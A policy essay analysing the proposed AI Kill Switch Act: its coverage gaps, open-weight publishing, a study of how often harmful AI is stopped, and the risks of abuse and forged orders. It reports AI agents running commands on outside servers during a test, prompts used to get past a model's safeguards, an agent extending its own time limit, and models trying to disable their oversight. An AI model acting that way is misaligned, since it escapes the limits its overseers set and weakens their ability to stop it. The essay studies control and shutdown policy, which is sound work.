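Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) presents it as a response to that breach and to the government's use of export law against Anthropic. But the bill text on Lieu's website has a drafting date of 13 July, a week before OpenAI itself linked its agents to the break-in. The breach may have hastened the bill, but the drafters can't have had it in mind, and the bill's wording fits the breach badly.

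A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast notes that the breach began during such a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, while the bill covers systems that a company offers to others.

The department's lawyers could argue the first point, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and agents running commands on a stranger's servers had plainly left one. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and the agents were still trying to complete their test tasks. Even if the department won that argument, it would still have to deal with the model being unreleased, so the bill probably would not have covered the breach.

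Congress could close the gap by making the exclusion for tests end as soon as a system affects computers or people outside the test, and by covering models that a company uses only internally. An emergency order would still have come too late in July, because nobody at OpenAI knew what to report until a week after many of the agents had finished. A duty to know where every internal run is and to keep it stoppable would have helped more.

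The June case also fits poorly. Amazon's researchers had used prompts to get past Fable 5's safeguards, but the model hadn't resisted a shutdown, hidden anything or caused deaths. The government could have claimed that the model was pursuing a goal Anthropic had not intended, and Anthropic could have replied that Amazon's work was itself red-teaming. The bill doesn't change export law, so an administration in a hurry might well use it again.

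The revenue test may also exclude new models. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so it had earned nothing in 2025. If "such technology" means each model separately, the bill would not cover the newest and most capable systems until the year after they had earned $500 million. This delay would not arise if the phrase means all of a company's large models together. The Secretary could settle the point when updating the definitions, which the bill would require within 90 days of enactment.

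Other parts of the bill are surprisingly broad. It sets no minimum harm for a loss-of-control scenario, and one of its examples is a system that alters safety restrictions or operational rules without authorisation. If a customer's coding agent extended its own time limit, as Sakana's research agent did, the company would arguably have to report it within 15 days. The department might receive so many trivial reports that it overlooked the serious ones.

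### What the bill can do about published weights

The bill describes a company that operates a system and offers it through a hosted service, a programmatic interface or a "similar mechanism". It's unclear whether a download page qualifies. A company that only publishes a model's weights may not count as operating the system, and may earn too little from the model to be covered.

If the bill did cover such a publisher, the publisher would have to remain able to shut down copies on other people's machines, which it can't do. A strict regulator could treat that as a ban on publishing the weights of the largest models, while a lenient one could limit the duty to copies that the company runs. The bill requires the Secretary to consider how companies make weights available when updating the definitions, which leaves this major question to regulation.

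California's legislature faced the same problem in 2024 with SB 1047, which required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". In the final version, this requirement covered only copies under the developer's control. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li had argued that a kill switch would discourage people from building on open models, for fear that someone might delete what they had downloaded. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

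A cloud company that hosts a large open model for paying customers, and earns enough from it, could itself be a covered company. It would then have to be able to stop the copies it runs. Perez proposes a broader emergency power over the infrastructure on which AI systems run. That power could be used against a criminal who rents servers for a very large model, if investigators can find the account. Neither measure would stop a model small enough to run on a laptop, such as Qwen 3.8 27B.

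### Perez's incidents and the survey of forty rules

Perez studied how often people stop harmful AI systems in practice, starting with some 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. He set the rules for classifying the cases in advance and had two language models from rival companies apply them separately. In about 80 per cent of the 1,213 cases he kept, nobody stopped the system.

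When deepfakes, fraud or biased scoring could in principle have been stopped but were not, somebody usually had a practical way to intervene, but nobody had clear legal authority to use it. In similar cases involving vehicles, robots and other systems that act by themselves, the technical means of stopping was mostly absent. To address both groups, a law would need to require a technical means of stopping the system and give someone the authority to use it.

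Perez also found that stops became more common as systems became more autonomous. This may simply reflect which systems can be stopped, so it isn't necessarily encouraging for AI agents. A company can take its self-driving taxi off the road, whereas a fake video that has already spread has no single operator and hardly counts as running.

Fixing the rules beforehand kept Perez from adjusting the categories to suit the results, and using two companies' models should catch some errors that only one model makes. Both models can still make the same mistake, especially if they learned from similar text, and news reports often leave out whether anyone could have intervened. The database also has a bias that no coding method can remove, because an operator who halts an agent before it does damage seldom makes the news. The 80 per cent therefore applies only to reported harms and doesn't measure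 how often attempts to stop AI systems fail.

The second part of the work surveys forty instruments for governing AI from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Seven contain binding requirements to stop a system or keep it stoppable. That proportion somewhat understates how often legislators have dealt with the subject, because the forty include companies' own policies. More importantly, Perez found no instrument that fully covers how the parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve and when the system may run again. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover preservation well and coordination in part, but it has no rule for restarting.

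### The case for a duty

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, argues in a statement from Congressman Ted Lieu's office that no law guarantees that the makers of the most powerful models can shut them down. Most can today, but each has a commercial reason to neglect the ability, since rehearsing a shutdown costs money and some large customers, including the Pentagon, want suppliers to have no control over a model after delivery. A legal duty would impose the same cost on every large competitor.

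Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network expects the duty to help the industry. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," he says. Railways partly support his view. In 1893 Congress required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes, which let the driver control the speed of the whole train. A railway that can stop its trains reliably can run them faster and closer together. But Beall goes too far when he predicts that developers with good shutdown controls will win customers from those without them. If buyers rewarded such controls that strongly, there would be less need for a law.

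Others care more about the government's power to order a shutdown. Connor Leahy of ControlAI says that the government must be able to shut down systems that threaten national security, and he regards the bill as a first step against the risk of human extinction. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute points to tests in which models tried to disable their oversight. The office also cites a poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. Few people would probably oppose an off switch in principle, so the poll is weak evidence of support for this bill's details.

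Anthropic has more experience of government-ordered shutdowns than any other AI company. It objected to the June order but, according to Perez, agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### Abuse, outages and attackers

In Townhall's *Skynet Panic or Power Grab* (2026), conservative columnist Jeff Charles warns of a government that could shut down AI technology "on a whim". The bill has some safeguards against this, including the consultation, a report to Congress and court review. But an official who wanted to punish a company could probably find a time when its system had pursued an unintended goal, and the company would stay offline while it appealed. Narrowing that definition, and making each order expire after a few days unless a judge extends it, would answer much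 of the objection without weakening the response to a real emergency.

This objection applies to the power to order a stop, but hardly to the duty to remain able to stop a system. Congress could enact the duty alone, but that would leave the government with the tools it used in June, which had fewer safeguards than the bill does.

TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the problem of continuity for businesses that build on these models, a problem Fable 5's customers faced in June. Under the bill, the Secretary would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, and could require milder measures, such as slowing a model down or moving work to a backup or an earlier version. A backup helps only if the customer has already tested it, and the bill does not require a hospital or power company that depends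 on somebody else's model to do so.

Security specialists worry that outsiders could use a kill switch. In August 2025 David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, wrote that building kill switches into chips would be a gift to hackers and hostile powers. Nvidia had a commercial interest in saying so, but General Power had raised much the same objection to destruct links. The objection applies less to the AI Kill Switch Act, which would not give the government its own switch. Officials would order a shutdown, and the company's staff would carry it out with controls that most providers already have. The drawback is that a shutdown would depend on the cooperation of profit-driven companies, as DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) points out.

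An attacker might find it easier to forge the order than to break into the controls. Each day of defiance could cost a company $20 million, so a convincing letter late on a Friday might be enough to take a model offline for hours. The bill has no procedure for proving that an order is genuine. The department could set one up cheaply, using a digital signature and a phone number it agrees on with companies in advance.
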